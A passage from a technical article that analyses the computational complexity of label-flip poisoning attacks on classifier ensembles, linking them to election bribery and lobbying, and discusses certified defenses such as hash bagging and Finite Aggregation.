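In a bribery problem, someone pays voters to change their votes and wants to spend as little as possible. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) began the study of the problem's computational complexity, mostly with a single price per voter. *Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2007) let the price depend on the vote the briber asks for. For example, a voter who likes two candidates almost equally may switch between them for a small payment but refuse any sum to support a third.

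Flip costs work the same way, and each part of the attack has a counterpart:

| Attack on an ensemble | Bribery in an election |
|---|---|
| Base model i | Voter i |
| Class c | Candidate c |
| Flip cost ρ(i,c) | Price of voter i for a vote for c |
| Number of label flips | Money spent |
| Targeted attack | Constructive bribery: make one candidate win |
| Untargeted attack | Destructive bribery: make the present winner lose |

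The match with bribery depends on separate training subsets, because paying one voter doesn't change another's vote. If changing each vote takes one label flip, the untargeted minimum is what election researchers call the margin of victory, which *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) defines as the smallest number of changed votes that changes the winner.

### Fixing the target's final vote count

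The targeted program is awkward because the chosen class c has to beat K − 1 rivals whose totals all change during the attack. Faliszewski handles this by fixing c's final vote count, V, in advance. Each comparison between c and a rival then becomes a fixed cap on the rival's total.

The caps need a small change for ensembles. Faliszewski counts a tie as a win for the preferred candidate, so every rival may have up to V votes. With ties going to the lower index, a class k may have at most

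$$V-s_{kc}$$

votes, where s_kc is 1 if k has a lower index than c and 0 otherwise, as before.

What remains is to give each base model one class, respect the caps, and use as few flips as possible. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which asks for the cheapest way to send a given amount through a network whose links have limited capacity. Each unit of flow is one vote:

| Link | Capacity | Cost per vote |
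|---|---|---|
| Source to base model i | 1 | 0 |
| Base model i to class k | 1 | ρ(i,k) |
| Chosen class c to exit | V | 0 |
| Any other class k to exit | V − s_kc | M |

The surcharge M is larger than the number of flips in any possible attack. A minimum-cost flow of N votes therefore sends as many votes as possible through c, up to V, and minimizes flips only among the flows that do so. Subtracting the surcharges from the total cost gives the number of flips. Because all capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow uses only whole units, so no model has to split its vote.

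(Faliszewski's own network is larger. It also covers voting rules under which each voter hands out several points, so it has separate nodes for each voter's points before and after the bribery.)

In the five-model example, A has three votes, and B and C have one each. C loses ties to both other classes, so each of them must end up with at least one vote fewer than C:

| Final votes for C | Cap for A and for B | Fewest flips | Models moved to C |
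|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | impossible | |
| 2 | 1 | impossible | |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 and 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 14 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 22 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

Two votes for C are not enough, because the caps then leave room for only four of the five votes. With three, the minimum-cost flow moves model 1 to C with two flips and model 4 with five, and leaves models 2 and 3 voting for A. The minimum is therefore seven flips. For V = 3, the surcharge can be 5 × 8 + 1 = 41, because five models at no more than eight flips each need at most 40 flips. Two votes go to other classes, so the flow's total cost is 2 × 41 + 7 = 89.

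Under Faliszewski's tie rule, two flips in model 1's subset would be enough for C to win, because they leave A and C with two votes each. A defender who used the election algorithm unchanged would conclude that two flips are needed instead of seven.

### How long the targeted attack takes to compute

Faliszewski solves one flow problem for each possible value of V, so an ensemble needs at most N of them. Each takes polynomial time, so the targeted problem takes time polynomial in the number of models and classes. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Aumann and Kraus, 2025) still cites the bribery problem among those solvable in polynomial time for plurality, the rule under which the candidate with the most votes wins.

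The defender can find the best V by binary search instead of trying every value. For a fixed V, the assignment is a linear program whose limits change linearly with V, so the minimum number of flips is a convex function of V. This means that if V + 1 votes require at least as many flips as V, larger values cannot do better than V. For 1,000 models, the search needs about 20 flow computations instead of up to 1,000.

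A simple way to solve each flow problem is to add one vote at a time along the lowest-cost open route. If a class is already full, the new vote can push an earlier one to another class, and the route's cost then includes the difference between the earlier vote's costs in the two classes. This takes N searches of a network with about N × K links. In theory, much faster methods exist. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of links, if the costs and capacities are not extremely large. An ensemble with 1,000 models and ten classes has about 11,000 links.

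If the defender has only bounds on the flip costs, they bound the targeted minimum just as they do the untargeted one.

### When some votes count for more

A developer may give accurate base models more influence by assigning each model i a weight ω_i. The class with the largest total weight then wins. The developer has to set the weights without using labels that the attacker can change, because otherwise a flip could alter the weights as well as the votes.

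Faliszewski and colleagues prove that bribery is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) when voters have both weights and prices, even with two candidates and a single price per voter. The proof starts from Partition, the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns each number into a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. All voters support the same candidate, and the budget is half the sum of the numbers.

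The other candidate needs at least half the weight to tie, and the briber can afford no more than half. The bribery therefore succeeds only if some of the numbers add up to exactly half the total. With voters of weight 2, 3, 4 and 5, the briber needs 7 and can buy the voters of weight 2 and 5. With weights 1, 5, 5 and 5, half the total is 8, but no group of voters adds up to 8, so the cheapest successful bribery costs 10.

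The problem can be solved in polynomial time if only the voters' weights or only their prices vary. However, *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (2017) notes that manipulating weighted elections is typically NP-hard even with a small fixed number of candidates, usually proved by a reduction from Partition. Weighted ensembles can also be hard to certify against other attacks. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) reduces subset sum to checking whether small changes to a test input can alter the prediction of a weighted ensemble of decision trees.

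### Flip costs are small numbers

The two-candidate proof needs prices as large as the numbers in Partition, which can be enormous. A flip cost cannot exceed the number of labels in its subset, so a cost of 10^18 would require a training set with at least 10^18 labels. The translation therefore doesn't produce training sets of reasonable size, and a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is good enough.

For an untargeted attack, such an algorithm follows from the knapsack method. It is still enough for some rival c to overtake the present winner a, because that argument never used equal weights. The old table listed the fewest flips for each reduction of the gap. With weights, the gap can take too many values, so the new table lists the largest reduction for each number of flips. Let H_i(b) be the most that b flips can narrow the gap using the first i models:

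$$H_i(b)=\max_{(r,\rho)\,:\,\rho\le b}\big[r+H_{i-1}(b-\rho)\big],\qquad H_0(b)=0$$

Each model has the same options as before, but every reduction is multiplied by the model's weight ω_i. The answer for rival c is the smallest b at which H_N(b) exceeds the gap, or equals it if c beats a in a tie.

Suppose model 1's vote counts three times in the five-model example and all others count once. A then has 5 points, and B and C have 1 each. Both rivals lose ties to A, so they have to close the gap of 4 by at least 5:

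| Flips allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction for rival B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Largest reduction for rival C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Two flips are enough, because they move model 1 to C, which leaves A with 2 points, B with 1 and C with 4. With equal votes the attacker needed five flips. The attacker benefits from the extra weight because it went to the model that takes the fewest flips to change.

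The table has N rows and one column per number of flips, so the running time for all rivals grows as K × N × n for n training labels. With 1,000 models, ten classes and 50,000 labels, that is at most about 1.4 billion comparisons. If the defender already knows an attack with 500 flips, the table can stop at 500 flips, which reduces the work to about 14 million comparisons. The weights can be any positive numbers, because the algorithm only adds and compares them.

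### Splitting the leader's votes

If votes have weights, a targeted attack can be hard to compute even when each vote takes few label changes to flip. Faliszewski shows that weighted bribery with vote-dependent prices is NP-complete even if every price is either 1 or one more than the whole budget, so the large numbers are in the weights rather than the prices.

The proof builds on a problem from Faliszewski and colleagues, in which the briber may not buy votes for the preferred candidate. There are three classes, and class 1 is the target and wins any tie. Class 1 has weight S, class 2 leads with weight 2S spread over n models, and class 3 has no weight. Changing a model's vote from class 2 to class 3 takes one flip, but changing it to class 1 takes more flips than the attacker can make.

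Class 1 wins only if neither rival has more than S, so the leader's 2S must be split into two equal halves, which is Partition again. If the four models voting for class 2 have weights 2, 3, 4 and 5, the attacker can move those with weights 2 and 5 to class 3, which leaves all three classes with 7. An untargeted attacker doesn't need an equal split, because any move that takes class 2 below class 1 or class 3 is enough.

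Real training labels can produce these numbers of flips. Each of the n leading models predicts the most common label in its subset, which has 2n labels for class 2 and 2n − 1 for class 3. One flip puts class 3 ahead. Class 1 needs at least a third of the 4n − 1 labels to win, which takes more than n flips if n is at least 2. The attacker gets n flips, and one additional model has weight S and a single label for class 1. The whole training set has at most 4n² labels, so the translation is polynomial. Forcing a chosen class on a weighted ensemble is therefore NP-hard for label flips too, even with separate subsets and three classes.

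If the weights are small whole numbers, a table of all possible class totals solves the problem. For K classes and a total weight of W, the table has about W^(K−1) entries. With W = 100, that is 10,000 entries for three classes but 10^18 for ten.

The problem also becomes easier if flipping a model's vote takes the same number of label changes whichever class it moves to. The attacker can then move every flipped vote to the target class, because moving it elsewhere would take just as many changes. For this case, Faliszewski and colleagues give an exact bribery algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the voters' prices (here, the numbers of label changes) are small. It tries every rival as the strongest one left after the bribery, and every amount that the briber could spend on that rival's voters. The algorithm would suit a defender who uses the gradient method of Sosnin, Müller and colleagues,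 which gives a single lower bound per model.

If the prices are large, Faliszewski offers an approximation scheme for the single-price case:

- Guess the highest price t that the cheapest bribery pays, starting from 1 and doubling each time. Exclude all voters who charge more.
- Divide the other prices by tε/N, where ε is the chosen error rate, and round them up.
- Solve the problem exactly with these smaller prices, and keep the cheapest bribery found over all guesses.

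Rounding adds at most tε to the total. For the right guess, an optimal bribery needs at least t/2 flips, so the scheme uses at most 1 + 2ε times the minimum number. A defender can use this bound to certify robustness. If ε is 0.05 and the scheme finds an attack with 110 flips, every successful attack needs at least 100. Few training sets are large enough for a defender to need this scheme.

No such scheme exists for vote-dependent prices unless P equals NP, because the prices in the hard cases are so small that an approximation with a low enough error rate would give the exact answer.

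### A chosen class on a single kernel model

A kernel model with fixed weights is a weighted vote in which each training label is a voter. Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that finding the fewest label flips that make such a model predict a chosen class is NP-hard, so they use greedy upper and lower bounds. But changing any label counts as one flip, whatever its new class. If no weight is negative, the problem is therefore weighted bribery with equal prices, which Faliszewski and colleagues solve in polynomial time. It can be NP-hard for these models only if P equals NP.

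Since every flip costs the same, the attacker should always relabel examples as the target class and should start with each rival's heaviest labels. The difficulty is deciding which rivals to take them from. Faliszewski and colleagues settle this by guessing r, the score of the strongest rival after the attack. For each r:

1. Flip the heaviest labels of each rival until its score is at most r.
2. If the target's score is not yet above r, flip the heaviest remaining labels until it is.

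The flips in step 1 are unavoidable for that r, and step 2 adds as much weight per flip as possible. A wrong guess for r still produces a working attack, so the fewest flips found over all guesses is the minimum. We only need to try values of r that equal a rival's score after it loses some number of its heaviest labels, and there are fewer than n + K of these.

Suppose class 4 is the target:

| Class | Weights of its labels | Score |
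|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

If r is 12, step 1 flips nothing and step 2 flips the 7 and two of the 4s, for a total of three flips. If r is 8, step 1 flips one label each from classes 1 and 2. Class 4 then has 9 points and already leads after two flips. Any smaller r takes at least four flips. The minimum is two, because a single flip leaves class 1 or class 2 with 12 points and class 4 with at most 8.

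In this case, the greedy upper bound is three and the lower bound is two. The greedy method first flips the label of weight 7, because classes 1 and 2 are tied and no other flip brings the target closer to the leader by more than 4. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* gives another example in which changing the heaviest votes first uses more bribes than necessary.

A straightforward version of the exact algorithm sorts the labels once and scans them for each r, which takes time proportional to n², the same worst-case growth as the greedy upper bound. A defender whose kernel weights are all non-negative can therefore replace both bounds with the exact number of label changes, with little extra computation. For ensembles with more than two classes, the knapsack method would then return the exact minimum attack size instead of a range.

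### Negative weights

Any hardness must therefore come from negative weights. A label with negative weight lowers the score of its class, so the attacker can use it against a rival. With two classes there is only one rival, but with more the attacker has to divide the negative weights among the rivals, much as it divides the leader's votes in a weighted ensemble.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues allow negative weights but don't give a reduction. A proof can start from a restricted version of Partition that Faliszewski and colleagues show to be NP-complete. In this version, each of the n numbers is at least 1/(n + 2) of the total, which we call 2S.

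The construction uses a training set in which every label belongs to the target class, and the model has two rival classes with no labels. Each number s becomes a label with weight −s. Another n + 2 small labels split a weight of −(S − ½) equally. The question is whether n flips can put the target class ahead of both rivals.

If the numbers split into two equal groups, the attacker gives one group to each rival. Both rivals then have −S and the target has −(S − ½), so the target wins.

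For the other direction, suppose the attacker moves labels with a combined size of m. The target keeps −(3S − ½ − m), and both rivals must be below that. Adding the two conditions gives

$$m>2\big(3S-\tfrac12-m\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m>2S-\tfrac13$$

Moving all n number labels gives m = 2S. Replacing any of them with a small label reduces m by at least

$$\frac{2S}{n+2}-\frac{S-\frac12}{n+2}=\frac{S+\frac12}{n+2}\ \ge\ \frac13$$

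which is too much. The last step holds because each number is at least 1, so 2S is at least n. The attacker must therefore use all n flips on the number labels. The target then has −(S − ½), so each rival must receive numbers that add up to at least S. Since the total is 2S, each receives exactly S, and the numbers split equally.

For the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7, S is 11 and each of the six small labels has weight −1.75. Four flips can give 4 and 7 to one rival and 5 and 6 to the other, which leaves both rivals at −11 and the target at −10.5. If the attacker gives 4 and 5 to one rival, that rival has −9 and stays ahead of the target.

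An SVM with small C can have these weights. If each example has one feature, the kernel multiplies the features of its two inputs, and the test input is 1, then each label's weight is its example's feature. The claim that forcing a chosen class is NP-hard is therefore correct for single kernel models in general, and three classes are enough to make it hard.

This proof also relies on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers and there are three classes, a table of possible scores gives the answer in polynomial time. With ten classes the table is usually too large, so a defender whose model has negative weights would still use the greedy bounds.

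## Overlapping training subsets, for one prediction and for many

When the training subsets are separate, the defender can add up the flips needed to change each vote. This doesn't work for bagging, where the models' random samples overlap and one flip can change several votes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, work out what an attacker can achieve against bagging, for one prediction or a whole test set. They make the black-box assumption that an attacker who changes a training example controls every model trained on it. Besides flipping labels, their attacker can insert, delete and alter examples.

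### A covering problem

Let S_j be the reach of training example j, the set of models that learn from it. Suppose class a wins at present and the attacker wants a rival c to overtake it. A controlled model can close the gap between them by u_i votes, where u_i is 2 if model i votes for a, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it already votes for c. As in the knapsack problem, the attacker has to close the gap by D = n_a − n_c + s_ac. The task is to find the smallest set F of examples that does this:

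$$\min_F\ |F|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\,\in\,\bigcup_{j\in F}S_j} u_i\ \ge\ D$$

As before, the minimal attack size is the smallest result over the K − 1 rivals. Unlike the formula for separate subsets, this one uses a union, so if two flipped examples reach the same model, that model counts only once.

Take seven models that cast 4, 2 and 1 votes for classes 1, 2 and 3, with ties going to the lower index. Models 1 to 4 vote for class 1, models 5 and 6 for class 2, and model 7 for class 3. Class 2 has to close the gap by 3. Suppose the attacker can flip these examples:

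| Training example | Reach | Gap to class 2 closes by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | models 1 and 5 | 2 |
| 2 | models 2 and 7 | 3 |
| 3 | models 3 and 6 | 2 |

Flipping the label of example 2 moves the votes of models 2 and 7 to class 2, which then wins by 4 votes to 3. The minimal attack size is therefore 1, compared with 2 when the subsets were separate.

A defender could try every set of r examples, but 50,000 labels allow about 2 × 10^13 sets of three.

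### Why finding the minimum is NP-hard

Given a list of elements and a list of sets, the set cover problem is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element. It is NP-hard, and it translates directly into a label-flip attack on a two-class ensemble.

For n elements, the construction uses 2n base models. The first n are element models, one for each element. Each set becomes one training example, and an element model trains on the examples whose sets contain its element. Each of the other n models trains on one example that no other model uses. All 2n models vote for class A, and class B wins ties, so the attacker needs to control n models.

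If k sets cover all elements, flipping the labels of their k examples affects all n element models, and B wins the tie. The minimal attack size is therefore at most the size of the smallest cover.

For the other direction, suppose k flips reach at least n models, and q of those flips are private examples. The private examples reach q models, so the other flips must reach at least n − q element models, which leaves at most q elements uncovered. We can cover each missing element by replacing one private example with a set that contains it. This gives a cover with at most k sets, so the smallest cover is no larger than the minimal attack size. The two numbers are therefore equal, and a fast algorithm for the attack would solve set cover fast.

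With six elements and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, the ensemble has twelve models, and the attacker must control six of them. Two flips are enough because the first two sets cover all six elements. One flip is too few because it reaches at most four models.

The proof uses the black-box assumption, but some real learning rules satisfy it. For example, if each base model votes for B whenever any of its training labels is B, one flip always changes its vote, and the true minimum for that ensemble is also NP-hard to find. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove a similar result for overlapping ensembles that return the median of their models' predictions. They reduce from partial set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that cover a given number of elements.

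Set cover stays NP-hard when no set has more than three elements, so the minimum number of flips is hard to compute even if each example reaches at most three models. It becomes easy to compute when there are two classes and each example reaches at most two models. Suppose the attacker needs to change the votes of t of the winner's models. Let μ be the largest number of examples that each reach two of the winner's models, with no model reached by more than one of these examples. Flipping these examples first gains two models per flip, and each later flip gains at most one. The minimum is therefore ⌈t/2⌉ if t ≤ 2μ, and t − μ otherwise. Standard matching algorithms find μ in polynomial time.

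### Approximating the minimum

An attacker doesn't need the exact minimum and can use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly flips the label that most reduces the remaining gap. In the twelve-model example, the algorithm starts with the set of four elements and then needs two more flips, so it uses three flips when the minimum is two.

A short argument limits how much the greedy algorithm can waste. Let k be the true minimum, and suppose the attacker still has to close the gap by D′. The k examples of the best attack would together close all of D′, so at least one of them closes D′/k or more. The greedy choice does at least as well, which means that each flip removes at least a fraction 1/k of what remains. After t flips, the remaining gap is at most

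$$D\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^t\ \le\ D\,e^{-t/k}$$

The gap is a whole number, so it has closed once this bound falls below 1, and the greedy algorithm uses at most k ln D + 1 flips. For 1,000 models, D is at most 1,001, so the algorithm uses at most about seven times the minimum, plus one. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover with n elements can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln n. The translation above keeps the minimum unchanged, so the same limit applies to label flips.

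A defender needs a lower bound instead, and the guarantee implies one. If the greedy attack needs 60 flips and D is 1,000, every attack needs at least nine. Two direct lower bounds are usually more useful.

For the simpler bound, the defender calculates how much each example could close the gap by itself. If the r largest values add up to less than D for every rival, no r flips can change the prediction. This takes little more time than listing which models each example reaches, but it counts a model more than once if several of those r examples reach it.

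The other bound comes from a linear relaxation, which allows fractional flips:

$$\min_{x,z}\ \sum_j x_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\le\sum_{j:\,i\in S_j}x_j,\qquad \sum_i u_i z_i\ge D,\qquad 0\le x_j,z_i\le1$$

Here x_j is the fraction of example j that the attacker flips, and z_i is the fraction of model i that the attacker controls. Standard solvers find the relaxation's optimum in polynomial time, and the defender can round it up because the true number of flips is an integer. For example, if the attacker must control three models and each of three examples is in the training subsets of a different pair of them, the relaxation needs only half a flip of each example. The total is 1.5, which rounds up to the true minimum of 2.

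The relaxation takes overlap into account. Suppose the attacker needs six models. A hundred examples all reach the same four models, and every other example reaches only one. The true minimum is three flips, which is also what the relaxation gives. Adding the two largest reaches gives 4 + 4 = 8, which suggests that two flips might be enough.

### Hash bagging

Random sampling can put a few training examples in many models' subsets. Chen and colleagues tested this on Bank, a two-class dataset of bank marketing records with 35,211 training examples. They trained 20 models, each on a random 5% of the data. An example appears in one model's subset on average, but by chance about ten examples should appear in six or more. Two well-chosen examples can then affect over half of the models and overturn any vote, even a unanimous one. In the experiment, changing two examples was enough to leave ordinary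 bagging with no certified predictions.

The fewest examples that reach more than half of the models put a ceiling on the robustness of the whole ensemble. If no example reaches more than Γ of the N models, r examples reach at most rΓ, so the attacker needs more than

$$\frac{N}{2\Gamma}$$

examples to reach over half. Chen and colleagues write G for the number of models and N for the number of training examples, and their printed bound has N where it should have G. With 50 models, 60,000 examples and a reach of 1, the printed bound would require 30,000 changes, although 26 are enough.

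The corrected bound doesn't show that a particular prediction is safe, because far fewer label flips can erase a narrow lead. Each label flip reduces the winner's lead in one prediction by at most 2Γ, so the defender can still use the certificate for separate subsets by dividing that lead by 2Γ instead of 2.

Hash bagging limits how many models each example reaches. It uses a hash function, which turns each example into a number that looks random but is always the same for that example. If each model should get 5% of the data, one hash function divides the examples among 20 models. For 40 models, a second hash function divides the same data among the other 20, so every example reaches exactly two models. Chen and colleagues found that hash bagging was about as accurate as ordinary bagging, and that its accuracy varied less between runs.

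They count an altered example as two changes, because its new hash value may put it in a different subset. To defend against label flips, one can compute the hash from the features alone, much as SS-DPA sorts by features, so that r flips affect at most r models per hash function.

This makes a certificate for one prediction easy to compute. For each rival, the defender assumes the attacker picks the r most useful models under every hash function, and checks whether these could close the gap. The certificate is exact for inserted examples, because the attacker can craft an example with any combination of hash values. An attacker who only flips labels must use the combinations in the existing data, so the true minimum can be larger.

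### Finite Aggregation

A larger reach can also help the defender. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the training set into kd small parts and gives each part to d of the kd models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, as it would with k separate subsets, but there are d times as many models. When d = 1, the design is the same as DPA.

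Suppose six models with separate subsets cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". A single poisoned example can move a vote from "cat" to "dog" and create a tie. Finite Aggregation with d = 2 has twelve models. In the same proportions, they cast six votes for "cat" and two for each of the other labels. If the two models that share a part never both vote "cat", one poisoned example can at most take one vote from "cat" and give two to "dog", so "cat" still wins by five votes to four.

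Their certificate uses the sum of the largest gains. If a is the predicted class and c a rival, poisoning part j closes the gap by at most

$$w_j=\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(1+[\,i\text{ votes for }a\,]-[\,i\text{ votes for }c\,]\big)$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The prediction is safe from r changes if, for every rival, the r largest w_j add up to no more than n_a − n_c − t_c. No w_j can exceed 2d, so for the same vote shares the certificate is at least as good as DPA's. It improves when the models that share a part disagree.

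These are the largest improvements that Wang and colleagues report on each dataset, all with d = 32. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images. The attack size is the total number of examples inserted and deleted.

| Dataset | Models in DPA | Models in Finite Aggregation | Attack size | Certified accuracy, DPA | Certified accuracy, Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 38,400 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
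| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,600 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 3,200 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in all three cases. The gains of three to five points required training 32 times as many models, each on as much data as before. With small d, the gains were smaller and occasionally negative. Against label flips, a defender would probably gain more from the shared features in SS-DPA, which also took much less computation.

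Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that hash bagging was most robust when each example reached exactly one model, and slightly less robust when they added more models. Different assumptions about the attacker can explain this. In Finite Aggregation, an attacker who chooses a part gets a fixed set of d models, some of which may be of little use. Under several hash functions, an attacker who inserts examples can choose the most useful model from each division of the data, so the damage grows in proportion to the added votes.

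### Flip costs when models share labels

All these methods assume that one flip is enough to control a model. When models share labels, a defender who knows how many flips it takes to change each model's vote can't add those numbers up, as the knapsack method does. If two models take three flips each, the same three flips might change both votes, or the attacker might need six different ones.

Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, gives an integer program for overlapping ensembles with two outcomes. It is based on partial set multicover, in which each element needs covering several times. Let ω_j be the number of changes in block j of the training data, S_j the models that use the block, ρ_i the number of changes model i needs, and t the number of models the attacker must change:

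$$\min\ \sum_j \omega_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j:\,i\in S_j}\omega_j\ \ge\ \rho_i\,\delta_i,\qquad \sum_i\delta_i\ \ge\ t$$

The variable δ_i is 1 if the attacker changes model i's vote and 0 otherwise. The program counts every flip in a model's data towards the number needed to change its vote, even if that flip would not help to change it. The attacker in the program is therefore at least as strong as a real one, so the result is a valid lower bound. In the example with two models, the program would count three shared flips as enough to change both votes. Finding the exact minimum would require knowing which sets of flips work on both models, which the separate numbers for each model don't show.

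### Many predictions from one poisoned dataset

An attacker who targets a whole test set must use the same flips for every input. Suppose three models with separate subsets vote on three inputs:

| Test input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Prediction | Changes if the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | model 1 or 2 |
| 2 | B | A | A | A | model 2 or 3 |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | model 1 or 3 |

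Controlling one model is enough to change any single prediction, so a defender who certifies the inputs separately can't guarantee any of them against one flip. But no single model can change all three predictions. For example, model 1 can't change the prediction for input 2, because it already votes B there. One flip therefore leaves at least one of the three predictions unchanged, although the defender can't tell in advance which one.

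Chen and colleagues compute the largest number of predictions that r changes can alter. An equivalent form of their program has four kinds of yes-or-no variables: p_j for flipping example j, q_i for controlling model i, z_mc for letting class c overtake the winner on input m, and y_m for changing prediction m:

$$\max\ \sum_m y_m\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j p_j\le r,\qquad q_i\le\sum_{j:\,i\in S_j}p_j$$

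$$D_{mc}\,z_{mc}\le\sum_i u_{imc}\,q_i,\qquad y_m\le\sum_{c}z_{mc}$$

As before, D_mc is the gap to close and u_imc is each model's contribution, but now for input m and rival c. If the optimum is 300 for a test set of 10,000, at least 9,700 predictions stay the same under any attack of the given size.

This number is exact under the black-box assumption. The assumption is stronger here than for one input, because it requires that a single change let the attacker set a model's vote on every input independently. Flipping one label rarely gives that much control, so for label flips the result is usually only a guarantee. Chen and colleagues mention that properties of the base models could improve this guarantee, and Ooi's program for separate subsets adds such information.

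For hash bagging, they replace the variables for training examples with a constraint that the attacker controls at most r models per hash function. This reduces the number of possible attacks to search from 2^n to 2^m, where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of models. The solver can also skip every prediction whose vote lead is too large for r changes to overturn.

### Dividing the test set into groups

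The program can still take too long to solve, so Chen and colleagues divide the test set into groups, solve the program for each group and add up the results. The attacker can then use a different set of changes for each group, so the sum is at least the true maximum and the guarantee remains valid. In the example above, putting inputs 1 and 2 in one group and input 3 in another gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the defender loses the guarantee that one prediction survives. With groups of one, this is the same as certifying each input separately.

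Chen and colleagues tested four datasets with 10,000 test inputs each. Bank and Electricity, a dataset of electricity prices, have two classes, while Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 have ten. For the number of changes in the table, this is how many predictions provably stay the same, whether or not they are correct:

| Dataset | Models | Changes | Ordinary bagging | Hash bagging, inputs certified separately | Hash bagging, inputs certified together |
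|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 2 | 0 | 9,009 | 9,209 |
| Electricity | 20 | 2 | 0 | 9,738 | 9,821 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 0 | 9,307 | 9,472 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 7,268 | 7,854 |

Controlling reach made much more difference than certifying the inputs together, which still reduced the number of predictions without a guarantee by 20% to 32%. With hash bagging and 20 models on Bank, the reduction was 29.7% for one change but only 4.6% for five. Allowing more changes creates more possible combinations, so it is easier to find one that changes most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

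For the two-class datasets, the solver found the exact answer for the whole test set within about 100 seconds. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reached the limit of two seconds per input and returned a loose bound, so the results for those datasets come from solving for groups of test inputs. On CIFAR-10 with 100 models and ten changes, solving for the whole test set at once guaranteed 5,974 predictions, only 12 more than certifying each input separately, while using groups guaranteed 6,469. Larger groups give better guarantees if the solver finishes, but its running time grows exponentially with group size. Allowing more time for the whole test set helped little, because the guarantee grew only with the logarithm of the running time.

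The hash-bagging ensembles have separate training subsets, so with 50 models and five changes there are only about 2.1 million sets of models to try. Checking each set against the 2,732 vulnerable CIFAR-10 predictions would take about 6 billion checks, which an ordinary computer can manage. With ten changes, there are about 10 billion sets.

Wang and colleagues take this direct approach for Finite Aggregation, but only for a single inserted or deleted example. On CIFAR-10 with 50 separate subsets, joint certification raised certified accuracy from 67.85% to 68.79%. With d = 32, the increase was only 0.42 percentage points, and on MNIST there was none.

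### Are many predictions hard even with separate subsets?

Chen and colleagues state that both of their programs are NP-hard. To prove this, they rewrite the program for ordinary bagging as a binary integer program and note that such programs are hard in general. This translation goes in the wrong direction, as described at the start, so it doesn't prove hardness. The set cover argument does prove that their program for ordinary bagging is hard, even for a test set with a single input. It doesn't settle whether the program for separate subsets is hard, because that program is easy to solve for a single input.

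The answer for many inputs comes from research on lobbying. In the optimal lobbying problem, people vote yes or no in several referendums, and a lobby wants to win all of them by controlling as few voters as possible. If voters are base models and referendums are test inputs, this is the problem of changing every prediction of a two-class ensemble whose models have separate training subsets. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2007) cites a proof by Christian and colleagues that the problem is W[2]-complete, which is strong evidence that it is hard even when the lobby controls only a few voters. Trying every set of r models out of N takes about N^r steps, and researchers don't expect an algorithm that keeps r out of the exponent of N.

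NP-hardness also follows directly from set cover. To find out whether k sets can cover all elements, make k + 1 copies of each set and add k empty sets. Call the total m. Build one base model for each of these m sets, plus m − 2k extra models, so that there are N = 2(m − k) models. Again, B wins ties. The votes are as follows:

- There is one test input per element. A set's model votes A if the set contains the element and B otherwise. Enough extra models vote A to give it N/2 + 1 votes, so the attacker has to change one of them.
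- There is one control input. All m set models vote A and all extra models vote B, so the attacker has to change k of the set models' votes.

An attacker with k flips must use all of them on set models to change the prediction on the control input. The prediction on each element's input then changes only if one of the chosen sets contains that element. The k flips therefore change every prediction exactly when the chosen sets cover all elements. The copies and empty sets make the vote counts possible without affecting the answer.

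For the elements 1, 2 and 3, the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and k = 2, this gives eight set models and four extra ones:

| Test input | Votes for A from set models | Votes for A from extra models | Votes to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Element 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Element 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Control | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Controlling one copy of each of the two sets changes all four predictions. The program for hash bagging includes separate subsets as a special case, so that program is also NP-hard, as Chen and colleagues claim.

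The difficulty depends on the number of test inputs. *A Simple Algorithm for Combinatorial n-Fold ILPs Using the Steinitz Lemma* (2025) gives an algorithm for lobbying whose running time is polynomial in the number of voters, multiplied by

$$2^{O(m^2)}$$

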